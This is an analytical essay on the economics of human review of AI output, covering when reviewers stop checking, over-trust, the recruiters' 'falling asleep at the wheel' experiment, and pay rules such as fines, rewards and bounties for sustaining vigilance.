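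Reviewers can also come to place lasting trust in a worse machine. Suppose a loan officer learns whether applicants repay only if she lends to them, and 80% of applicants would repay. A machine that recommends 70% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones will recommend 560 good borrowers and 60 bad ones per thousand applicants. If she follows its recommendations, she sees that most of her borrowers repay, but she never learns that 240 of the applicants she turned down would have repaid too. Her belief about the machine eventually settles, but it may be wrong.

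Both failures depend on the supervisor ignoring the machine's advice in cases she does not verify. A doctor who knew how common the disease was could also learn about the machine's error rate from how often it recommended a biopsy. In the example, the better machine recommends 180 biopsies per thousand patients and the worse one 340. Few doctors would keep count in their heads, but a hospital could easily record it for them.

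### How many clean drafts are enough?

Before a reviewer can safely stop checking, she needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below her threshold. If the true rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row are all correct is (1 − q)^k. A clean run therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any error rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. To rule out rates above a threshold of q†, she needs

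k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†),

which is about 3/q†. In the example from *Counting the Bandages* where checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85%, this comes to 352 drafts. That assumes each check finds any error that is there. If checks find only 80% of errors, as the officer's do, a clean run is weaker evidence and has to be longer.

| Threshold | Clean checks needed | Needed if checks find 80% of errors |
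|---|---|---|
| Claims officer, 2.5% | 119 | 149 |
| Lijo's example, 0.85% | 352 | 441 |
| Insurer, 0.0625% | 4,792 | 5,990 |

At 500 claims a month, the officer could check 149 claims in less than two weeks, but reaching the insurer's figure would take her a year. By then the insurer may well have replaced the AI with a new version, and the evidence about the old one would no longer settle the question. The claims she checks must also resemble those she later approves unread, because she would learn little about the AI's error rate on house fire claims from finding no errors in a thousand windscreen claims.

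An AI can fail the test even if its error rate is well below the officer's threshold. One that errs in 1% of claims, for example, has only a 30% chance of getting 119 in a row right. A test that allows one error would pass such an AI more often, but it takes 188 claims, even with perfect checks.

The officer has no reason of her own to collect the evidence the insurer needs. Each check costs her 5 in time and effort, so 5,990 checks would cost her almost 30,000. The result would matter mainly to the insurer, so the insurer would have to pay for the checks.

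### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Lijo also calculates what it costs to be wrong about the error rate. If the reviewer believes it is m times lower than it is, her average loss per draft compared with a well-informed reviewer is

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer who believes that the AI is ten times more accurate than it is causes a loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the damage from escaped errors as well as her own time. But she finishes about 12 minutes sooner, so a manager who measures only her speed would think she was doing well. If she instead believes that the AI errs ten times more often than it does, the loss is only 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust the AI too little than too much.

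That advice needs a qualification for highly accurate AI, because the formula holds only if the over-trusting reviewer still checks something. In this example, she checks nothing when the AI's error rate is below 8.5%. Her loss is then κ(x − 1 − ln x), where x is the AI's error rate divided by q†. This loss shrinks as the AI improves because a well-informed reviewer would not have checked much either.

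| AI error rate | Loss from believing it is ten times lower | Loss from believing it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 5% | 15.6 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 2% | 2.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 1% | 0.1 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

Below an error rate of about 3.1%, distrust causes a larger loss than over-trust. This threshold depends on the stakes. If an escaped error counted as a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, tenfold over-trust in an AI that errs in 1% of drafts would again cause a loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. The officer and the insurer could therefore disagree about which mistake is worse, even if they agreed on everything about the AI.

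### Giving AI reviewers a false error rate

Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI model that reviews financial briefs written by another model. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the source of each. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes. Lijo put a wrong figure into 30% of the 40 briefs, then had the model review the same briefs both when told the true error rate and when told the rate was 3%.

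With the false rate, the model made about 7 fewer lookups per brief than with the true rate, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Under the time values in its instructions, the model saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of expected damage.

Errors escaped only in reviews where the model never looked up a line that would have exposed the mistake. Whenever it did look one up, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors because it didn't look, not because it couldn't recognise them. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

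Lijo acknowledges that the experiment is not evidence about people. It tested a single AI model that had explicit penalties for checking and for errors, which few human reviewers have. It also gave the model the false belief directly, so it cannot show how a reviewer would form one.

There is some evidence that people's checking depends on the errors they have seen. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites work by Bahner and colleagues (2008) in which people who had seen an automated aid make a mistake checked its advice more. Reviewers of an accurate AI see few mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the officer would find one error every two and a half months, even if she read all 500 claims each month.

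## Why team accuracy can fall as the AI gets more accurate

If a better AI leads the reviewer to stop checking, more errors can end up in the finished work. At an AI error rate just above her threshold of 2.5%, the claims officer reads every claim and catches 80% of the errors, so 0.5% of claims are still wrong after review. If the AI then improves to just below 2.5%, she approves everything unread, and the share of claims that are wrong after review jumps to almost 2.5%. The AI's own error rate has to fall to 0.5% before that share returns to its earlier level.

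| AI error rate | Officer checks? | Escape rate | Officer's loss per claim | Insurer's loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | yes | 0.6% | 6.5 | 60 |
| 2.6% | yes | 0.52% | 6.3 | 52 |
| 2.4% | no | 2.4% | 6.0 | 240 |
| 1% | no | 1% | 2.5 | 100 |
| 0.5% | no | 0.5% | 1.25 | 50 |

The officer's own loss, including her effort, falls steadily as the AI improves, so she sees no sign in her daily work that the results have got worse.

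The jump would be just as large with a more skilled officer. At the threshold, her checks correct a share c/B_d of all claims, which is 2% whatever her detection rate. If she caught 95% of errors, she would stop checking once the AI's error rate fell to 2.1%. Just before that point, only 0.1% of claims would still be wrong after review. To match that without her checks, the AI would have to make 20 times fewer errors.

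At an insurer with many officers, the escape rate would rise gradually instead of jumping, and then fall, because the officers would not all stop checking at once. Suppose their thresholds are spread evenly between 1.5% and 3.5%. As the AI's error rate falls from 3.5% to 2%, the escape rate rises from 0.7% to 1.6%. It returns to 0.7% only when the AI's error rate has also fallen to 0.7%.

With graded checking, the escape rate jumps only if the officer must first open the policy. If opening it carries the earlier set-up cost of 2, the rate jumps from 1.24% to 3.2% when she stops checking.

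### A recruiter who looks only at doubtful cases

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who sees the AI's confidence in each candidate as a score x between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·x^(a−1) and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1 − x)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, all scores are equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores bunch near 1 and bad candidates' scores bunch near 0.

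A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can decide on the score alone, or look closely at the candidate, which always reveals whether the candidate is good but takes effort that reduces her payoff by C. She uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into a probability P that the candidate is good. If she decides without looking, her chance of a mistake is P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller. She looks only when that chance is greater than C, which means P lies between C and 1 − C.

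Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that the accuracy of a reviewer's decisions is U-shaped in the AI's precision. She is always right when the AI is useless, because she examines every candidate, and when it is perfect, because she can rely on its scores alone. In between, she decides some cases on scores that are sometimes wrong. The table applies his formulas to a pool in which half of the candidates are good and examining one reduces her payoff by a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

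| AI's accuracy on its own | Candidates decided without looking | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 20% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 84% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 97% | 99.8% |

The dip is shallow because the recruiter skips the close look only when her chance of a mistake is below 10%. In general, her error rate cannot exceed C. A deep dip can therefore occur only when checking takes a lot of effort compared with what the reviewer herself stands to lose, as it does for the claims officer near her threshold.

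The theorem also requires the recruiter to review every candidate when the AI is useless. She does so only if the share of good candidates is between C and 1 − C, a condition Dell'Acqua does not state. If only 5% of candidates were good, she would reject them all without review and be right 95% of the time, and no AI could lower her accuracy below that.

The model also makes the strong assumption that the recruiter's checks are perfect. Dell'Acqua says that with imperfect checks the curve would be J-shaped, so accuracy would be higher with a perfect AI than when the recruiter works without help. The assumption also leads to his second theorem, that underrating the AI never makes a recruiter's decisions worse. He points out that the model leaves out people who reject an AI more accurate than they are.

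### A check whose price depends on what the reviewer believes

*Does AI Help or Harm?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that AI advice never lowers the average quality of a person's decisions if there are only two possible states of the world, such as a good or a bad candidate. The proof covers any set of actions and payoffs, so it is much more general than the case Boyacı and colleagues studied. It requires the cost of information to be uniformly posterior-separable, as the entropy cost is, which means that the cost depends only on the uncertainty the person removes.

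The proof generalises Boyacı and colleagues' argument about spreading out a person's beliefs. Decision quality is a convex function of her belief before she looks, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Looking replaces parts of the graph with straight lines but leaves it convex. Because the graph is convex, spreading out her beliefs cannot lower average decision quality. The same argument applies when a more informative AI replaces a less informative one.

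Dell'Acqua gets a different result because checking in his model takes a fixed amount of effort, whatever the recruiter already believes. Suppose half of all claims are payable, wrongly paying or wrongly rejecting a claim lowers the officer's payoff by 250, and an AI tells her with 90% accuracy which claims to pay.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Lump-sum check costing 30 that reveals the truth** | | |
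| Effort per claim | 30 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 100% | 90% |
| **Entropy cost with λ = 62.5** | | |
| Effort per claim | 37.7 | 14.7 |
| Correct decisions | 98.2% | 98.2% |

With the lump-sum check, the AI's advice reduces her expected loss from guessing to 25, so a check that costs 30 is no longer worthwhile. With the entropy cost, she still wants to be 98.2% sure. The AI's advice has already brought her from 50% to 90%, so reaching 98.2% takes less than half the effort it would take without the advice.

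Most reviews of AI output probably take at least some fixed effort, since the reviewer has to understand the case no matter how sure she already is.

Even where the two-state theorem holds, it applies only to the reviewer's own objective. In the earlier example of an officer under time pressure, a machine that checked whether policies were valid halved her wrong decisions but raised wrongly paid claims from 1.8% to 9.6%. If a wrong payment costs the insurer 10,000 and a wrong refusal costs it 250, the insurer's average loss per claim rises from about 240 to about 970. The officer gives both mistakes equal weight, so by her standard the machine improved her work.

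### Advice that ends a useful search

With three possible states, AI advice can lower decision quality even by the reviewer's own standard. *Does AI Help or Harm?* gives the example of a doctor who decides whether to treat patients of three kinds and faces an entropy cost of learning each patient's kind. An AI identifies every severely ill patient without error but can't tell the other two kinds apart. The treatment rates without AI follow from the paper's figures.

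| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Low risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates her patients mainly because some may be severely ill, and in doing so she also finds many of the low-risk patients who would benefit a little from treatment. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, the remaining benefit is too small to justify the effort of investigating, so she sends everybody else home untreated. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient, but she saves effort worth 0.244, so she is better off overall.

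The paper calls this "concentrated shutdown". Something similar could happen at an insurer if an AI picked out every fraudulent claim. Officers who read claims to look for fraud also notice duplicated invoices and small overpayments, but they might not read the claims just to find those.

Advice can also draw attention to the wrong place. In the paper's second example, a person sorts cases into four categories. A correct decision is worth 30 in each of three serious categories and 5 in a routine one, which contains 62% of cases. Attention takes so much effort that without advice she only tries to tell the serious categories apart and never labels a case routine. An AI flags some cases as 70% likely to be routine. For those cases, the routine label becomes worth using, and she puts less effort into distinguishing the serious categories. The paper calls this attention dilution. The loss is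 about 0.6% of the value of her decisions, so the example shows that the effect is possible but gives no reason to think it is important.

In a sorting task with entropy costs, attention dilution of this kind requires at least four categories with different stakes. If all the categories matter equally, or there are only three, AI advice never does harm. This rule doesn't apply to the doctor's problem because she has three kinds of patient but only two actions.

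For any case where harmful advice exists, the paper shows how to build a series of increasingly informative AIs that first lower decision quality and then raise it. The early AIs give the harmful advice more and more often, and the later ones increasingly replace it with the full truth. Dell'Acqua's U-shape can therefore occur without a lump-sum check. Making advice easier to understand can also lower decision quality, because advice discourages people from looking for themselves only if they can interpret it.

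### Workers who overrate the AI

The models so far assume that reviewers know how accurate the AI is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) drop this assumption. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes time t₀ to set up. The AI attempts it and fails with probability q, and the worker then reviews the result for time t, which reduces the failure rate to q·e^(−t). Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects.

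Qi and Wang prove that a worker who knows q completes more successful projects as the AI improves. If she overrates the AI enough, the number she completes falls over some range of improvements and can drop below what she would achieve without AI. If she underrates it, the number still rises, but more slowly.

The result is about the number of successes rather than accuracy. In the model, a worker with correct beliefs reviews until the failure rate is 1/(t + t₀ + 1), where t is her review time and t₀ is the set-up time. As the AI improves, she shortens t, which raises this rate, so a larger share of her finished projects fail, up to the point where she stops reviewing altogether. The table uses a set-up time of nine minutes and assumes that each minute of review corrects about 63% of the remaining failures. The worker who overrates the AI believes its failure rate is the square of the true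 rate, so she believes a 50% rate is 25% and a 30% rate is 9%.

| AI's success rate on its own | Failed projects, correct beliefs | Successful projects, correct beliefs (no AI = 100) | Successful projects, AI overrated (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 8.5% | 106 | 102 |
| 70% | 8.9% | 112 | 97 |
| 90% | 10.0% | 125 | 125 |
| 95% | 5.0% | 132 | 132 |

When reviewers have correct beliefs about the AI's accuracy, they accept more failures in order to do more work. This trade-off may suit a company producing advertisements, where a failed draft wastes little more than the time spent on it, but it is bad for an insurer that loses 10,000 whenever an error gets through.

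When the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the worker who overrates it believes that it succeeds 91% of the time. She mistakenly skips the review, and 30% of her projects fail. When the AI succeeds 90% of the time, her beliefs are still wrong, but the error no longer changes her decision, because a well-informed worker would skip the review too.

### The recruiters' experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on the applicant's mathematical ability. He built the applications from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which had measured that ability, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

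He randomly assigned the recruiters to an AI that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or "perfect", or to no AI, and told them how accurate their AI was. They assessed four applications without AI and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications, for which they got no feedback. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
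|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The weaker AI's one-point lead in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for a real difference comes from the second measure, which gives more credit for confidence when a decision is right and less when it is wrong. Its p-value was 0.06, or 0.05 after Dell'Acqua adjusted for the recruiters' experience and initial accuracy. He had registered both measures in advance. Recruiters did better on average with either AI than with none, but the improvement with the 85% AI was not statistically significant.

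The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. They also clicked to reveal slightly more information, but that difference was not significant, so they mostly spent longer thinking about the same facts.

This pattern only partly fits the model, in which a recruiter without AI works hardest. In the experiment, recruiters without AI took about as long as those with the 85% AI, and those with the weaker AI took longer than either group. The stronger AI may therefore not have reduced anyone's effort. Perhaps the weaker one increased it, because recruiters had to work out when to believe it. Boyacı and colleagues' model allows for this, since advice can turn a case that a person would have dismissed into a close call.

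Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% of participants who reported considerable experience in recruitment, the weaker AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points compared with no AI, while the stronger one raised it by 1.0. Among the others, the weaker AI raised it by 0.4 points and the stronger one by 2.5. These comparisons are between small groups and have wide margins of error, so they justify little beyond further study of the role of experience.

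Popular accounts have sometimes claimed more than the data support. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with none, but the estimates suggest they did better. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 retelling, calls the results "clear and striking" without mentioning that the gap in correct decisions was not statistically significant.

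### Would the AI do better alone?

Jason Collins compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of their AIs in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), a blog post about the experiment. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right 75.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. Those with the stronger AI were right 74.4% of the time, although they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention.

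The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI support him. With the 85% AI, they overrode about 26 recommendations in every 100. For 74.4% of their decisions to be correct, they must have corrected about 8 errors and overridden about 18 correct recommendations. They accepted only about 7 of the AI's 15 errors, so wrongly overriding the AI lowered accuracy more than wrongly deferring to it. The same was true with the perfect AI, which recruiters overrode 15% of the time even though they knew it was right in more than 99% of cases.

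By the same arithmetic, users of the weaker AI would have had to correct about 24 of its 25 errors while wrongly overriding 23 correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, since recruiters got only 72% of decisions right without help. The figures are regression estimates and the AIs' accuracy is approximate, so they may not fit together exactly.

People sometimes override good advice even when they know how good it is. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants in the treatment group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than other participants. They knew its recommendations were 85% accurate, yet the answers they replaced them with were right only about 25% of the time.

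Collins's objection does not apply to every task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with just over a third for the people alone. The teams also beat the roughly three-quarters that a hypothetical player would have got right by always picking the best AI on the team for each question. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of more than 100 papers, which found that groups of people and AIs outperformed people alone. But Collins asks whether they outperform the AI alone, which this finding doesn't address.

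If the claims officer never raises false alarms, the team is never less accurate than the AI, because her checks can only remove errors. When she stops checking, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. The comparison then shows that the insurer is paying her for nothing, but not that it should dismiss her. At an AI error rate of 2.4%, her checks would save the insurer 192 per claim if it could get her to make them.

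The officer can do worse than the AI if she acts on alarms that are mostly false. The model assumes that she ignores such alarms, but the recruiters apparently did not ignore theirs.

### Has anybody found the same effect again?

No direct replication of the recruiters' experiment seems to have been published. Collins doubts that one would succeed, because the p-value was close to 0.05 and the two AIs differed in more than their accuracy. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85% accuracy, so the wording may have caused the effect. The practice rounds could not have made the difference obvious, since over eight applications the stronger AI would have made 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker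 one 2. Collins is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the closest test, an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, given an AI's estimate of the probability and a link to a Google search. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. If confident advice reduced people's effort enough to lower their accuracy, a graph of these results would bend downwards somewhere. This is essentially the convexity test from *Does AI Help or Harm?*, applied to data.

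The graph was approximately convex. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this reduced their accuracy by less than the better information raised it. On this evidence, a more informative AI would have made the participants more accurate. The experiment does not refute Dell'Acqua's result, because it used different people, a different task and the AI's estimate for each statement instead of a general description of the AI's quality. It does suggest that accuracy does not usually fall when people put in less effort.

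Agarwal and colleagues also found support for Collins. When the AI was confident, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave their own information too much. With GPT-4o as the fact-checker, the best arrangement left uncertain statements to people and was more accurate than full automation. When the researchers recalculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

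A less accurate AI can also be a good partner for reasons unrelated to effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 110 people received advice from AIs that differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People reached 78% accuracy with an AI that was right 55% of the time but had informative confidence. With AIs that were right 66% of the time, they reached between 67% and 78%, depending on how informative the confidence was. An employer whose team becomes less accurate with a new AI should therefore check whether the new AI's confidence is less informative than the old one's before blaming the reviewers.

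### When an upgrade makes the team less accurate

In the claims example, an upgrade can raise the escape rate only if the officer was checking beforehand and stops afterwards. The rate then rises if the new AI error rate is more than (1 − h) times the old one, where h is the officer's detection rate. If the officer detects 80% of errors, an upgrade must cut the AI's errors to less than a fifth to make up for the lost checks. Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the escape rate from 2% to 1%, but cutting it from 3% to 1% raises the escape rate from 0.6% to 1%. Small upgrades are therefore riskier than large ones. If the officer detected only 9% of errors, almost any upgrade would lower the escape rate, because the lost checks would have caught so few errors.

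Losing her checks also has to be abrupt, or to affect mistakes that matter more to the insurer than to her. The models point to four situations in which this can happen:

- Each check has a cost that she cannot reduce by looking more briefly, such as opening and understanding the file.
- The AI settles the question that made a case worth reading and leaves smaller ones open.
- She overrates the AI. If she believes that its error rate is half the true figure, she stops checking at a true rate of 5%, and the escape rate jumps from 1% to 5%.
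- She and the insurer weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, so that advice which reduces her total mistakes increases the expensive ones.

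## What it costs to pay people to stay vigilant

An insurer that wants the officer to keep reading claims as the AI improves has to give her more to gain from finding an error. She checks if q·h·B_d is at least c, so the smallest stake that keeps her checking is

c/(h·q).

At an AI error rate of 2.5%, the required stake is 250, which the reviewer already loses if she misses an error. It rises to 2,500 at 0.25% and 25,000 at 0.025%. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires a tenfold increase in the stake, even though each claim takes her as long to read as before.

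The stake's cost to the insurer depends on how often it has to pay. The insurer would pay a reward for a correct claim nearly every time, while the officer would rarely owe a fine for missing an error.

### Fines and rewards

Suppose the insurer traces every missed error and fines the officer c/(h·q) for each one. Even if she reads every claim, she misses a fifth of the errors, and her fines average 1.25 per claim whatever the AI error rate. Her wage has to cover 6.25 per claim, 5 for her effort and 1.25 for the fines. The insurer gets the 1.25 back, so her vigilance costs it only 5 per claim. As before, though, few officers could pay such fines.

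If the insurer cannot fine her, it could instead reward her for each claim that turns out right. The reward has to be as large as the fine, because she responds to the difference between her pay for a right claim and a wrong one. At an error rate of 1%, the reward is 625. She would earn it on 99.8% of claims if she read them all and on 99% if she read none. The insurer would pay her about 624 per claim, or 312,000 a month for 500 claims, for effort that she values at 2,500.

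An agency rent is economists' term for pay that a worker receives only because the employer cannot see her effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, study these rents in investment projects where people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, and this "free-riding effect" raises the worker's rent. They conclude that AI can increase both workers' rents and the demand for their labour, contrary to standard predictions.

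### The human-AI contracting paradox

Few employers would pay rents as large as the officer's. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, examines what employers do instead. In its model too, the payments that keep a worker vigilant are inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton summary produced with the help of generative AI, a rational firm may respond by limiting or delaying its use of AI, by letting the AI work unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do any of these even when a vigilant person working with the better AI would produce the best outcome.

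All three responses can occur in the claims example. The table shows the insurer's cost per claim, which includes missed errors and the pay needed for vigilance but not the rest of the officer's salary.

| AI error rate | AI alone | Officer rewarded for correct claims | Officer, if the insurer could see her effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 224 | 105 |
| 2.5% | 250 | 299 | 55 |
| 1% | 100 | 644 | 25 |
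| 0.25% | 25 | 2,504 | 10 |

If the insurer could see whether the officer read each claim, it would pay her to read them in every row. If it has to reward correct claims instead, it prefers to use the AI alone once the error rate is below about 2.8%.

An insurer whose AI errs in 5% of claims would also turn down a free upgrade to one that errs in 2.5%. Its cost is 224 now and would be at least 250 after the upgrade. It would accept the upgrade only if the new error rate were below about 2.2%, and it would then stop paying for vigilance. Qi and Wang cite a related result by Guan and colleagues (2025), in which the machine that is most accurate on its own may not give the best results once people respond to it.

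The third response is to delay adopting AI, which happens if processing a claim without it costs the insurer 150. If the insurer could see reviewers' effort, it would adopt any AI with an error rate below 7.25%, but if it had to rely on rewards for correct claims, it would wait until the rate fell below 1.5% and then leave the AI unsupervised.

Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Halving the checking cost would halve every reward in the example, but the saving would disappear if the AI's error rate also halved.

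A more durable remedy, which Wharton also suggests, is an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the AI erred in 1% of all claims but in 6.4% of the 1,000 complicated ones. If the insurer rewarded the officer only for correct decisions on complicated claims, it would have to pay about 98 for each, or less than 10 per claim averaged over all claims. She would find about 51 of the 100 errors, which is worth 51 per claim to the insurer. Rewarding her on every claim would cost 624 per claim, and she would find 80 of the errors.

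### Pay that depends on the final result

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, asked whether a better pay rule could avoid these costs. In their model, a worker sees the AI's output and chooses an effort level from 0 (submitting it unchanged) to 1 (catching every error). Each further unit of effort is at least as tiring as the last and adds at most as much to the chance of catching an error. The AI errs with probability p, written q in the claims example. The worker knows p and the pay rule, and pay cannot be negative.

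Their Theorem 3.1 covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs. If the worker is risk-neutral, sustaining effort above any chosen minimum requires expected pay of at least

C/p,

where C is a constant that depends on the minimum. Extra effort can improve the final output only when the AI has made an error, so it raises final accuracy by just p times the increase in the detection rate. To make the effort worthwhile, pay must therefore climb with accuracy at a rate proportional to 1/p. A straight line that climbs so steeply and never goes below zero is very high by the time accuracy approaches 100%.

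Theorem 3.2 extends the result to any pay rule based on which final outputs were right, as long as an additional correct output never reduces pay. The rule can involve random spot checks, a target for overall accuracy or comparisons with other workers. Expected pay must then be at least

μ⁻¹(C·ln(1/p)),

where μ is the worker's utility from money. For a risk-neutral worker, this is simply C·ln(1/p). It still has no upper limit, but it grows far more slowly than the first bound. When the AI error rate falls from 2.5% to 0.025%, 1/p grows 100-fold and ln(1/p) only about 2.2-fold. The second theorem therefore rules out a fixed budget for vigilance at every level of AI accuracy, but it does not show that every pay rule is as expensive as a reward for each correct claim.

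Both results hold only if pay cannot be negative. With fines, the insurer's cost stayed at 5 per claim at every error rate. Both also require pay to depend only on whether the final output is right, so an officer who corrects an error by reading carefully earns the same as one who approves a correct recommendation without reading it.

The proof of Theorem 3.2 also requires one pay rule to work at every AI error rate. An insurer that knows the rate can pay less by pooling claims. Suppose the AI errs in 1% of claims, and the officer gets a single bonus if 100 claims in a row all turn out right. Her chance of the bonus is 82% if she reads them all and 37% if she reads none. A bonus of about 1,105 is enough to make reading them all worthwhile, and reading only some is worse for her than reading all or none. The insurer then pays an average of 9 per claim instead of 624.

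The saving requires a lot of verification, because somebody has to establish the right answer to every claim in the pool. The pool also has to grow as the AI improves, to about 1,000 claims at an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. The insurer has to revise the bonus after each upgrade too. If the AI's error rate dropped to 0.1% and the insurer kept the pool of 100, reading all the claims would raise the officer's expected bonus by only 83, for effort of 500.

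### Bounties for caught errors

The insurer could instead pay the officer a bounty each time she finds an AI error. Neither theorem applies, because the bounty depends on what the AI did as well as on the final result. The bounty must be as large as the fine would be, but the insurer pays it only when she finds an error, so the expected cost is 5 per claim at any error rate.

Her income would be very uneven. At an error rate of 0.25%, she would earn an average of one 2,500 bounty a month, but none in 37% of months. At 0.025%, she would have a 30% chance of going a whole year without one, however carefully she worked. The bounty at that rate would also exceed the 10,000 that the insurer saves by catching an error, so the insurer would sensibly stop offering it once the error rate fell to 0.0625%, its own threshold for checking.

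A bounty also gives the officer a reason to report errors without reading anything. If she flagged every claim as wrong, she would be right whenever the AI was wrong and would collect an average of 6.25 per claim for no effort. Deducting 6.5 for each false report would remove this incentive, as would requiring her to name the clause or invoice that proves the error.

Disputes are harder to prevent. If an adjudicator wrongly accepted one false report in 100, a bounty of 2,500 would make each false report worth 25 on average, five times the effort of an honest check. The insurer would save 2,500 whenever it persuaded the adjudicator that a genuine error was a matter of judgement. An officer who expected this would discount the bounty and check less. An officer would also lose future bounties if she told the engineers about a type of policy that the AI always misread.

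Bounties therefore suit work where errors are easy to prove once found, such as a wrong sum or a program that crashes.

### Paying people to think for themselves

A bonus for independent work looks simpler, since the employer does not have to prove that the AI erred. *When Thinking Pays Off* reports an experiment with such bonuses. In it, 180 people, in three groups of 60, had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves. If they classified it themselves, the AI's answer disappeared first.

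One group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. The second earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had chosen to solve the task. The third earned 3p plus a 6p bonus for solving, available only when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
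| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the share of answers that people accepted from the AI. The bonus on every photograph did not make them more accurate, partly because some people chose to solve a task themselves but then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Several said they did this for the money. The 45% in the table overstates how often people copied the AI, since a person who honestly solves a task will often reach the same answer.

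The targeted bonus seems to have worked better, especially on photographs where people usually beat the AI, but the evidence that it raised accuracy is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a standardised difference of only 0.09 as highly significant (t = 5.04). With 60 people in each group, the t-statistic would normally be about 0.5. The weighted tests seem to have treated 120 people as several thousand independent observations. The fall in acceptance of the AI's answers is large enough to be convincing even with only 120 independent observations.

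People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and completed fewer photographs than those without a bonus, so an employer who offers this kind of bonus should expect slower work.

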